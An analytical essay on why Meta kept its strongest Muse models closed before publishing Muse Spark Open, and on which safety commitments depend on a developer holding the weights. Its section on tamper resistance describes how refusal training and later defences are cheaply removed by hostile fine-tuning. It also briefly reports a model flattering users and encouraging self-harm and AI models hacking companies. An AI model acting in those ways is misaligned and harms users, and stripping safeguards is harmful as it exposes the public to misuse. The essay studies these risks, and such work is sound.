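Zuckerberg mentioned open source once in his July 2025 memo, to say that Meta would need to be careful about it. He mentions it at least 16 times in the essay, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, but the essay is also many times longer.

Zuckerberg's tone had changed, and he now wrote that it would be "a mistake to restrict" the open source ecosystem. While the Trump administration was promising to stop Chinese companies from using distillation on American models, he defended the practice on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). In the interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were raising. In the memo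 a year earlier, the only risk he had attached to open source was sharing too much.

Zuckerberg's commitment to publish had changed far less. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying that, with the new division up and running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". The word "some" left Meta free to choose which models to open, a freedom Zuckerberg had claimed in 2025 and in earlier interviews. He did not commit to opening the best model, or to opening any model within a fixed time of its launch.

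Alongside the essay, however, Meta made one promise that people could check.

### The weights of Muse Spark 1.2

Meta said on 10 August that it would open the weights for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. This was more specific than its earlier statements about its commitment to openness because it named a model and a rough timeframe, though it set no deadline.

Meta published the promised model as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. The announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), calls it the open-weight version of Muse Spark and gives no version number in its text. But Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), relaying a SiliconANGLE report, says that Meta built it on Muse Spark 1.2, and the file name of the announcement's artwork includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".

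Meta had promised only "a version" of the model, and it gave the open version additional safety training because people who run it themselves are outside the controls on Meta's services. Mixpeek, a software vendor, notes that the weights behind Meta's paid Spark service remain closed. Researchers can therefore study a closely related model, which may behave differently from the one Meta sold.

Muse Spark Open also weakens one of the arguments Zuckerberg gave investors in July 2025, that some models were becoming too large for most people to use. It has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as Maverick and fewer than half as many as Behemoth. Meta says it will run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That is about 1.25 bytes per parameter, so the model has to be compressed below the usual two bytes to fit. Few households own two such computers, but seven hosting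 companies, including Together AI and Groq, offered the model on the day of release, and developers can pay them by the token to use it.

### The Muse licence

The two open models have very different licences. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*. This standard open source licence doesn't restrict users by size or purpose, so Glimmer has none of the restrictions that the Open Source Initiative objected to in the Llama licences. Meta still hasn't released everything people would need to rebuild the model from scratch.

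Meta wrote a Muse Model License for Spark Open and says its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. Users must pass an access gate to download the weights from Hugging Face. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that the main restriction applies to businesses that, together with their affiliates, have earned more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past twelve months. They must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model or its derivatives as an online service. Developers may fine-tune the model or distil smaller ones from it.

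The 700-million-user clause in the Llama licences affected only a handful of very large companies, but the new threshold is low enough to apply to a medium-sized software company. Unlike the Llama clause, it reportedly uses a rolling period, so a start-up could grow into it. The reported terms also count affiliates, so a large company could not avoid the threshold by working through a small subsidiary. However, the condition covers a narrower activity. A bank with billions in revenue could apparently run Spark Open for its own staff without asking, but a cloud company of the same size could not resell it.

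This lets Meta have roughly the conversation about revenue that Zuckerberg told Patel he wanted with the big cloud companies. The hosting companies Meta names as partners have presumably had that conversation. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, sets no comparable limit: it publishes its models under permissive licences similar to MIT's, and anyone may sell access to them.

### How far behind the open model is

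No published result appears to compare Wonder Full and Spark Open on the same independent test, which would be the obvious way to measure the gap between Meta's tiers. Muse Ember scored 36 in November on the Intelligence Index, the most widely quoted composite score, which is produced by the model-evaluation company Artificial Analysis. But Ember is neither Meta's best closed model nor an open one. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in the index from time to time. The current version, 5.0, combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, as Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index*. Comparing one model's spring score with another's autumn score would confuse differences between the models with changes in the test.

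Spark Open is based on Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta was already selling by 5 August, at least ten weeks before it released the open weights. When the weights came out, Meta had already replaced Spark 1.2 with Spark 1.3, and it had launched Wonder three days earlier.

Meta's Spark models can improve a lot in ten weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Spark 1.2 on GDPval-AA, which compares models' answers to professional work tasks in pairs and turns the results into an Elo rating, as in chess. Spark 1.2 scored 1631, against 1371 for Spark 1.1 a month earlier. Under the usual Elo formula, the newer model would win about 82 per cent of comparisons with the older one.

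Artificial Analysis (2026) also independently compared 1.2 with 1.3, and found that the score on Tau3-Bench Banking, a simulated banking customer-service test, rose from 35 to 52 per cent. This is the closest thing to a like-for-like figure for the gap, but it is rough, because it compares the closed version of 1.2, before the extra safety training, with a closed model that Meta has since surpassed. Artificial Analysis also identified this test as the largest contributor to 1.3's overall improvement, so it is unusually favourable to 1.3. On a test of reasoning over long documents, 1.3's score fell from 1.2's 83 per cent to 79 per cent.

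The evidence for Wonder's abilities is mainly Meta's own claims. Meta ran a comparison of Wonder Full and Spark 1.3 on tasks that it chose and had not targeted in the later stages of training. It reported that Wonder Full did better on them than Spark's trend would predict, and credited a larger and stronger underlying model. The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model* quotes Alexandr Wang calling the Wonder models "competitive with the best models out there", and adds that Meta's standing among its competitors will depend on outside testing.

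Other developers also publish strong models, so the gap between Meta's own tiers is a poor guide to what the public can download. In August, Artificial Analysis tested Spark 1.2, then Meta's newest closed model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat it on GDPval-AA with 1685 points, enough to win about 58 per cent of comparisons. Meta accordingly limits its claim for Spark Open to the United States. In Meta's own results, as Arab 48 reports them, Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test where Kimi K3 scored 85, though Spark Open did better at choosing and using tools.

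### Retreat, pause or two tiers

Meta has resumed open releases but has not returned to its practice of 2024, when anybody could download the best model it offered. Meta prefers to call the change a pause. Zuckerberg wrote of resuming open releases once the new division was running, and Adnkronos likewise described Meta as having suspended its open approach while it reorganised. The release dates partly support this account. Meta released no open model in its main line of language models for the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, and then released two within ten weeks.

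"Retreat" was a fair description from April to early August 2026, when every Muse model was closed. It still fits the flagship, but it is now misleading for Meta's policy as a whole, because Meta has published a model with more parameters than any Llama it released, about ten weeks after it began selling the closed original.

Meta's models are best described as falling into two tiers. Meta sells its strongest models and publishes smaller or slightly older ones, which is very close to what Siegler predicted in July 2025. Ember is an exception, because it is small and closed. The pattern is also based on only two open releases, and Meta does not appear to have promised to publish Wonder or set any rule for how long a model stays closed. If Meta opens Wonder after a few months, it will look as though it is only delaying open releases, while if Spark Open has no successor, "retreat" will be a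 more accurate description than two tiers.

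## Why did Meta keep its best models closed?

Meta executives, reporters and critics have offered four explanations: the models were too dangerous to publish, publishing them would help competitors, they were too large for outsiders to use, and Meta needed to earn money from them. The evidence best supports the commercial explanations. Meta's leaders were already discussing a closed flagship in July 2025, within two weeks of setting up the division that would build it. The worrying test results that Meta later cited came from that flagship, so they came after those discussions began. They still gave Meta a separate reason to keep that one model closed.

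### Biological risk

Alexandr Wang gave the most specific safety explanation at the Bloomberg Tech conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026, two months after Meta launched Muse Spark. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by The Star as *Meta AI chief sees opportunity in models’ giving health advice* (2026), he said the model had raised elevated concerns about biological risk during development, which helped inform the decision not to make it open source. He didn't describe the concerns but said Meta had mitigated them before release. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes him telling Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological risk, though several other risks were also elevated.

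Telecomlive reports that Muse Spark stayed closed because Meta could not safely contain the risks of an open release. Bloomberg's weaker wording, "helped inform," allows for other reasons and is more reliable because Wang was speaking to Bloomberg.

His explanation makes sense as far as it goes. A model can be safe enough to offer as a service but too dangerous to publish, because a developer that runs the service can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the residual risk acceptable for the model's "deployment within Meta AI", which is a narrower finding than that the weights were safe to release. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, recently tested several open-weight models with her colleagues. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she said that removing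 their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". If Muse Spark contained dangerous biological knowledge, refusal training would have given little protection once anyone could download the model.

On 30 July 2025, more than eight months before Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Wang and others had reportedly discussed a closed model earlier that month. They can't have been reacting to tests of Muse Spark, because their new division had hardly had time to start work on it. Safety also doesn't explain what happened to Behemoth, which Meta reportedly held back because it performed poorly.

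Zuckerberg's July 2025 warning was about future systems, so he could have been sincere without having any test results. But a general worry about superintelligence is a weak reason to close Muse Spark, which Wang conceded in the June interview was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models".

Wang's safety reason predated the launch, however. Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Its sources said Meta first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and to make sure that open versions added no new level of safety risk. They also said Wang had indicated that some of the largest new models would stay proprietary, and they did not tie this to a safety test. So the safety check governed when Meta might open some models, but Meta had apparently already decided to keep others closed.

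Another reason for caution is that Wang reportedly favoured closed models before Muse Spark existed, so the biological finding supported a choice he already preferred. He is also one of the few people who know what the tests found.

### What competitors took from Llama

Zuckerberg raised the second explanation on the July 2025 earnings call, when he wondered whether publishing very large models was mainly helping competitors. He did not say which competitors, but reporters most often name DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose reasoning model R1 caused alarm in Silicon Valley in January 2025.

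Some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek's R1 had incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture, according to the CNBC report that Newsio reprinted in December 2025. CNBC's unnamed sources said this had strengthened the case inside Meta for changing its strategy. The Next Web made a similar argument in April 2026, citing R1 and the smaller models that DeepSeek had built on Llama and on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models. It said Meta had given a competitor "crucial leverage".

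A competitor can often copy a model's architecture without its weights, because developers often describe the architecture in papers. The architecture is the model's design: how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one computes. DeepSeek did need the weights for its smaller models, because it made them by taking finished Llama and Qwen models and training them further on text generated by R1. Keeping Llama's weights private would have prevented DeepSeek from using Llama this way, but to keep competitors from copying its architectures, Meta would also have had to stop describing them.

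Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights, and *Life After Llama* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods among the other things Meta did not disclose. A company worried only about biological misuse would mainly want to withhold the weights, since knowing the parameter count would not help anyone cause biological harm. Keeping the other details secret fits better with a fear of competitors.

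Still, DeepSeek's use of Llama can't explain much by itself. Meta released Scout and Maverick openly in April 2025, about ten weeks after R1 drew wide attention, and suggested then that it would publish Behemoth too. Zuckerberg had also wanted other developers to build on Llama as a standard, as DeepSeek had done.

Meta was learning from DeepSeek as well. In January, Fortune (2025) relayed a report in The Information, based on one anonymous employee, that Meta had set up four "war rooms" to study the company. Two were to work out how High-Flyer, the fund behind DeepSeek, had lowered the cost of training and running its models. A third was to find out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth was to consider how Llama might be restructured to resemble DeepSeek's models. A Meta spokesperson said only that the company regularly evaluated all competitive models.

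The borrowing reportedly went further with Avocado, Meta's next flagship, which the company would not share. Bloomberg's sources said Meta was training it with the help of three open-weight models from competitors, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*.

Zuckerberg doesn't seem to think that learning from a competitor's models is wrong. He defended distillation in his August 2026 essay, even though, as Chan notes, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of distilling Anthropic's models. He could still prefer not to make copying easier, but it would be inconsistent for him to complain that DeepSeek had cheated by learning from Llama.

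Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that publishing a model gives little away when competitors have others just as good. Muse Spark came fourth on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at launch, with 52 points against 57 for the two leaders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so OpenAI and Google would probably have learned little from its weights. Developers further behind might have learned more, and other companies might have cut into Meta's revenue by running the model and selling access to it for less.

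### Models too large to share

The third explanation comes only, or almost only, from Zuckerberg. He gave it on the same call, while Behemoth was still unreleased, so he may have been thinking partly of that model.

Releasing a very large model can be less useful because few can run it, but its size doesn't make the release harmful. Size is therefore a reason to withhold a model only if those few are competitors, or if preparing the release would cost more than it is worth. It also doesn't explain why Meta has kept smaller models closed.

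### Heavy spending and paid access

Many outside observers have preferred the fourth explanation. It fits Bloomberg's report of 10 December 2025 about a model that customers would pay to use. The next day, Sun (2025) linked the change to intense pressure to show a return on Meta's spending. The Next Web wrote in April 2026 that a closed model would bring "economic relief". That month the start-up newsletter TWiST Ticker wrote that Meta, having put $14 billion into Scale AI, "presumably has to start earning that cash back SOMEhow" (*Meta has a Spark of intelligence*).

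Meta was spending heavily. It had raised its forecast of 2025 capital expenditure, mainly for servers, networks and data centres, to $70–72 billion. By Sun's account, it had also pledged $600 billion for infrastructure in the United States over three years, mostly for AI. That averages $200 billion a year, nearly three times the 2025 figure. The Scale deal was an additional expense, as were pay packages that *Life After Llama* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called the model a bellwether for the whole effort.

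Meta's large AI bill does not prove that it closed its models to recover the money, though, and its own statements from July 2025 complicate that explanation. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors on the earnings call that she did not expect generative AI to be "a meaningful driver of revenue this year or next year" (Meta, 2025). She also said the company wasn't really thinking about selling its computing capacity to outsiders. Much of that capacity served the systems that rank posts and advertisements, where she reported strong returns. So Meta did not need to recover all of its AI spending by selling models.

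On the same call, Zuckerberg described a slower plan. Meta would build the technology, put it into products for billions of people, and try to make money from those products only once they led their markets. He expected this to earn a much higher return than renting out machines.

Meta had a commercial reason to keep a model closed. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the decision to publish a model would be harder if the model itself became the product. By June 2026, Wang was saying that Meta's models would stand out for their health advice, and Meta had enlisted more than 1,000 physicians to help curate the training data for it. If Meta had published the weights, any competing app could have offered the same advice.

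Selling access gave Meta a second reason to keep its best models closed. When a developer publishes its weights under a permissive licence, any hosting company can run the same model, and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. The developer can still charge for access but has trouble charging much more than other hosts. If it keeps the weights private, it has no competition for that exact model.

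Meta moved towards paid access in stages. In April 2026 it gave selected partners a preview of an API for Muse Spark. In July it opened the next version to outside developers, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, and it has since added Muse Code and Muse Ember. This is roughly what Bloomberg's sources had described in December, which makes their account of the motive more believable. Zuckerberg's 2024 case for openness had also relied partly on Meta having no model sales to undercut, which was no longer true once Meta sold access.

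### The return to open releases as a test

Meta's return to open releases in August 2026 helps in comparing the four explanations, because each gives reason to expect something different. The expectations below were worked out after the event, so a good match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

| If the main reason was | Meta would be expected to | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
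| Safety | Keep anything as capable as Muse Spark closed until it had made the weights themselves safer | Opened a version of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2, after extra safety training |
| Fear of helping competitors | Hold back recent large models and forbid others to learn from open ones | Opened Spark 1.2 after replacing it, and allowed distillation |
| Size | Open small models and keep large ones closed | Opened one with 816 billion parameters and kept Ember, its smallest, closed |
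| Revenue | Sell the best models and limit resale of the open ones | Sold Muse Wonder and restricted resale of Muse Spark Open |

Size does worst, because hosting companies took up even a model as large as Muse Spark Open.

The evidence that Meta kept its best models closed because of competitors is mixed. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company promised to open a version of it, but Meta had released a better one by the time the weights came out. Meta therefore kept a lead of some weeks. But it also allowed distillation, which is odd for a company worried about what others might learn. By then Zuckerberg was also presenting open American models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the Chinese competition that had reportedly made some people at Meta doubt openness had become his reason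 for it.

Safety is the hardest explanation to judge. In April, Meta kept a model closed partly because of its biological risks. Six months later, it published a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a later and stronger relative of that model. The two decisions are consistent if Meta had meanwhile removed dangerous knowledge from the model, or if better tests had shown the danger to be smaller than it first looked. They are much less consistent if the extra safety training mostly taught the model to refuse, since Guerra's team found that kind of protection easy to remove.

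Revenue best explains Meta's choices. Meta kept its strongest models for paying customers, opened a large model only after it had something better to sell, and wrote a licence that mainly restricts companies that resell access. That restriction protects Meta's sales, but it does nothing to stop a terrorist and little to stop a competing laboratory that only wants to study the weights. Revenue would also explain why Ember is closed when Meta's other small models are open, since Meta built Ember for work that businesses will pay for in bulk.

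Revenue explains why Meta held some models back, but not why it went back to publishing others. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to reassure investors, and to have a political argument for support from users and government. In April, Axios had called the approach a hedge, open enough to win over developers but closed where the biggest models "confer a competitive edge". It noted that Alibaba had also recently kept its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary. The two companies have very different safety records but made the same choice within months of each other, which points to a shared commercial incentive. Wang would answer, with some reason, that dangerous capabilities appear in every company's models as they grow.

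### How outsiders saw the closure

Few people, if any, publicly praised Meta for closing Muse Spark. Those who might have welcomed the decision had reservations about closure as a remedy, or wanted far more than that.

Guerra's findings are the best argument for what Meta did, but she does not oppose open models. She calls them a central part of the AI ecosystem and points out that closed models can be tampered with too. In her account, getting information from a model is one small step towards a biological attack, because the attacker must still obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent. She would put obstacles at every stage, including screening synthetic DNA orders. On that view, keeping weights private is one useful obstacle among several, and its usefulness depends on the model.

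Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development. Responding to Zuckerberg's August essay, he told Chan that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control far more capable models. Closing Muse Spark would not have addressed his concern, because a developer can lose control of a model even if it has never shared the weights.

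Developers mostly saw Meta's retreat as a loss. *Life After Llama* reported concern among people who had built projects on Llama, and called Meta's departure as the leading American champion of open weights "a significant loss for the developer community". Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg in August that open models matter, particularly for defending public systems against hackers. But he also disliked the idea of a world that ran on Meta's models, even fully open ones, because he thought only Meta would benefit.

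Writers have more often implied than stated that safety was a pretext. The columnist in Advisor Perspectives came closest to saying so on 31 July 2025. He thought Zuckerberg's talk of superintelligence had helped Meta through a change of course that might otherwise have looked like an embarrassing admission, but he did not claim that the safety concern was false. Many of the writers who attributed the closure to money did not mention safety.

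Zuckerberg did little to hide his commercial reason, which he raised hours after the memo on a call that anyone could listen to. It is fairer to criticize him for giving the public the more flattering of his two reasons than to call that reason a pretext. Wang's June 2026 statement is open to a similar objection. He cited the biological tests but, in the remarks that Bloomberg reported, did not mention that Meta had begun offering the same model to business partners.

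## Which safety commitments can a developer keep or break only if it holds the weights?

After releasing a model, a developer can properly monitor its use, close abusers' accounts, repair safeguards and withdraw the model only if it has kept the weights to itself. It can keep or break promises about what it does before release, such as testing the model and publishing the results, whether or not it then gives the weights away. Closing its best model let Meta make promises that it could not have kept for Llama, but also made some breaches harder for outsiders to detect.

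### Four tests for a commitment

A commitment can be breached only if it is specific, it has a date or trigger, it stays within the developer's control after release, and outsiders can check it.

The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It commits a developer to checking the identity of anyone who wants to use a model's advanced hacking abilities before releasing a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself.

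That promise also has a trigger: it takes effect when a model reaches a stated level of ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this an "if-then" structure. A promise can also be tied to a date, as in METR's template, which requires a full risk assessment of the developer's most capable model on the market at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Without a date or trigger, a developer can always say it hasn't done something yet.

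Open and closed models differ most in how much control the developer has after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing safety framework to open-weight models. The researchers work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They found that many of the original measures relied on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release.

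Finally, somebody outside the company has to be able to find out what it did. Anyone can see whether a report appeared by launch day, but finding out whether staff reviewed suspicious accounts last week nearly always requires the company to publish figures or let an auditor in.

Many published promises would fail at least one of these tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta. All twelve cover safeguards on deployed models, eleven cover the security of weights, and nine give conditions for halting a release. But METR recorded whether each subject appeared, and it describes some entries, such as those on outside oversight, as intentions.

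### Eight commitments, open and closed

A promise's wording determines whether it is specific and has a trigger, so the second column of the table gives an example that would pass both tests. The other columns cover control and outside checking.

| Commitment | A wording precise enough to break | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Run named tests before launch and after each major change | The developer controls this, but must also test altered copies. Outsiders can repeat tests on the same file. | The developer controls this. Outsiders can repeat only the tests that the service allows. |
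| Publishing a report | Publish the results and the release decision by launch day | Anyone can spot a missing report and check many of its claims against the weights. | Anyone can spot a missing report, but must take more of its contents on trust. |
| Securing weights | Meet a named security standard before the model reaches a stated ability | This matters until release day, after which there is nothing left to steal. | This matters for as long as the model is dangerous. Outsiders may learn of a failure only from a leak or an audit. |
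| Monitoring use | Check for listed kinds of misuse and publish figures each quarter | The developer sees only what happens on its own service. | The developer can see all use of its service. Outsiders depend on its figures or an auditor. |
| Banning abusive accounts | Close an account within a set time of confirming abuse | A banned user can run a copy elsewhere. | A ban cuts off access, at least until the user opens another account. Outsiders see few of the cases. |
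| Repairing safeguards | Fix a confirmed flaw within a set number of days | The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. | A repair reaches every user. Outsiders can check whether the flaw still works. |
| Staging access | Admit each new group only after named results | The developer can do this until it publishes the weights, and not afterwards. | The developer can pause or reverse at any stage. Outsiders can usually see who has access. |
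| Withdrawing a model | End access if tests find a stated danger | The developer can stop its own downloads but cannot recall copies. | The developer can end public access, and anyone can see that it has. |

Meta's policy covered securing model weights even while Meta was still publishing its best language models. Open developers, like closed ones, have a reason to prevent theft during development, because a thief could get the model before the safety tests are complete. The commitment no longer applies once the developer publishes the weights.

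### What a developer can still do after publication

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, whose downloads reached more than 3 million a month. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better one, but it could not have replaced the copies already in use.

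A developer can monitor and ban users only if they use its own service. In November 2024, after Reuters reported that the Chinese military had built tools on Llama, a Meta policy director said any such use was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* pointed out that Meta had no means of stopping it, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could cut off a customer's access. A ban is still an obstacle, though a determined customer might get around it by signing up under another name.

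After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still slow the model's spread by halting downloads, and can make a dangerous model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Companies that host open models can also check customers' identities and monitor use. But those are the hosts' commitments rather than the developer's, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can go to another or run the model privately.

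The cost of running a very large model also limits who can misuse it. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest open models therefore comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This limit offers less protection than it seems to, because one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

Unlike the other four, staging access is mostly useful before the weights are public. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, the American developer of the open Inkling models, describes several possible stages. Selected defenders might use the model first, then the public under monitoring. The developer can also let customers fine-tune a model on its servers without giving them the weights, so it can still monitor their use and revoke access.

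Z.AI reportedly followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through its paid interface, and published the weights last. This is Z.AI's own account, repeated in a framework that its staff helped write. Still, outsiders could check such a sequence if a developer announced the conditions for each stage in advance. Publishing the weights can't be reversed, so a developer has to act on any promise to proceed cautiously before then.

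### How well safeguards survive further training

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards that reliably stay with the model are those built into the weights. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs that a user can leave out. The value of a promise to make an open model safe therefore depends largely on whether training can produce safeguards that survive further training by others.

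People who hold a model's weights can undo ordinary refusal training, as Steph Guerra's tests at RAND showed. The UK AI Security Institute found that people could also quickly and cheaply undo the existing methods of making that training harder to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, each a small adjustment to the weights. In other researchers' tests, the best defences have held for only several hundred steps. Even several thousand steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

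Two later papers help explain the gap. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a set of standard tests for this kind of resistance, because researchers had been using different attacks and measures of success, which made their results hard to compare. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines six defences and points out that the attacker decides how long to keep training, so a defence may fail soon after the point where its inventor stopped testing. For two of the defences, repeating the original tests with a different random starting point or small changes to the set-up could overturn the published conclusions.

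The most promising alternative is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, reports that filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added later, with no significant loss of performance. The filtered model could still answer dangerous questions if someone gave it a document containing the answers. Other attempts have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and suggest that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests.

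In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged O'Brien and colleagues' result. Two models can give the same answers while their weights respond differently to further training. The researchers took an unfiltered model, changed how its weights expressed what it had learned, and, using few resources, reproduced the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues had credited to filtering. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once this effect is taken into account. A filtered model may still contain less of the information that was filtered out when its developer publishes it, so filtering is still worth doing. But on this evidence, a developer can't yet promise that the missing knowledge will be hard to put back.

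Because of this uncertainty, an open developer has to test what a skilled person could make the model do after altering it, whereas a closed developer can reasonably test the model together with its filters and monitoring. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. A promise not to release anything above a risk threshold is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of release, as Meta's risk thresholds do.

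In October 2025, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open model families. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned staged access. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing its model against hostile fine-tuning before release, though the others may have done more than they documented. Thinking Machines has since reported a similar test on Inkling. It trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to open models already available.

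### What outsiders lose when a model closes

Closing a model restores the developer's control but deprives everyone else of valuable evidence. Researchers who have the weights can repeat the developer's tests on the same file, even years later, and check whether the model behaves as the developer claimed. Outsiders who use a closed model see only the answers the service returns, and the developer can change the model or its filters between visits.

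A developer may report that it removed dangerous biological knowledge from a model. If the model is closed and refuses every question on the subject, an outsider can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. Researchers with full access can investigate which is true. The UK AI Security Institute considers such full-access audits and the selection of training data the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models. Thinking Machines notes that researchers had to study open weights directly to discover how shallow refusal training is.

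Open weights don't expose every breach. They don't show whether the developer ran its tests before or after launch, and if the training data is secret, they give only indirect evidence of what the developer filtered out. Some large open developers also fail to give researchers consistent legal protection for good-faith safety testing, as Casper and colleagues point out. Publishing weights therefore helps outsiders check claims about the model much more than claims about the company's conduct.

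Promises to monitor use and ban users are meaningful when a developer keeps its model closed, but they are hard for outsiders to check because the work happens almost entirely on the company's own computers. If the company stopped monitoring for a month, the model would answer ordinary questions as before. Outsiders might learn of the lapse only from an employee, an auditor or some harm that monitoring should have prevented.

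A closed developer can make up for part of this by giving outsiders access. Under METR's template, the developer would give independent evaluators the most capable versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards and records of the model's reasoning, unless the model counts as similar to or safer than one already assessed. Such a promise can pass all four tests if the developer names the evaluators and lets them publish. If they can't publish, the public still has to trust the developer's account of what they found.

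### A closed model with an open relative

Meta sold Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model and then published a close relative of it, Muse Spark Open. It may well do so again. Alexandr Wang has said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

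The value of the safety promises made for the closed model depends mostly on what the related open model can do after someone modifies it. If the company really removed a dangerous ability from the open model before releasing it, only the closed model has that ability, and every safeguard around it still protects people. If the company only trained the open model to refuse more firmly, a capable attacker can probably modify it to get the same help.

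Security is the clearest case. METR's template requires strong protection of a model's weights unless a more capable model is already available for download. By the same reasoning, a thief gains little by stealing a closed model if a related open model can do everything it can. Guarding the closed weights still protects the public from any ability the company left out of the open model. It also protects the company's newer models if they share the same defences.

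Monitoring and bans still protect people from users who would not bother to switch to Spark Open. They can also help the closed model's customers, for instance if the company looks for conversations about self-harm. They do much less against a determined abuser, who can rent Spark Open from a host. Several companies host it, so even the strictest host can't protect the public by itself.

Repairs also become less useful, because the two models share most of their training. A flaw in one may well exist in the other, and the company can fix only the closed one for everybody. An attacker can also study the open model in private, without risking a ban, and then try the attacks that worked there on the closed one. Withdrawing the closed model would do little to reduce a danger that both models share.

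Tests and reports on the closed model provide useful evidence about the related open model's abilities, but a finding that the closed model was safe to offer behind filters doesn't show that the open one is safe to download. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever the form of release changes. Meta says Spark Open met its release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026). For the reasons above, those criteria need to cover altered copies. METR's template also follows European guidance under which later versions that a company builds from the same original training run count as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that accepts this can't treat its risk assessment as finished when it launches the closed version.

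The closed period may give people the longest-lasting protection. If the company used it to study misuse and let defenders repair their systems, the benefit remains after publication. Meta sold Spark 1.2 for weeks before publishing a related model, which was long enough to learn something, but selling a model does not by itself amount to staged access. Meta would also have to say what it was looking for and what finding would have made it stop.

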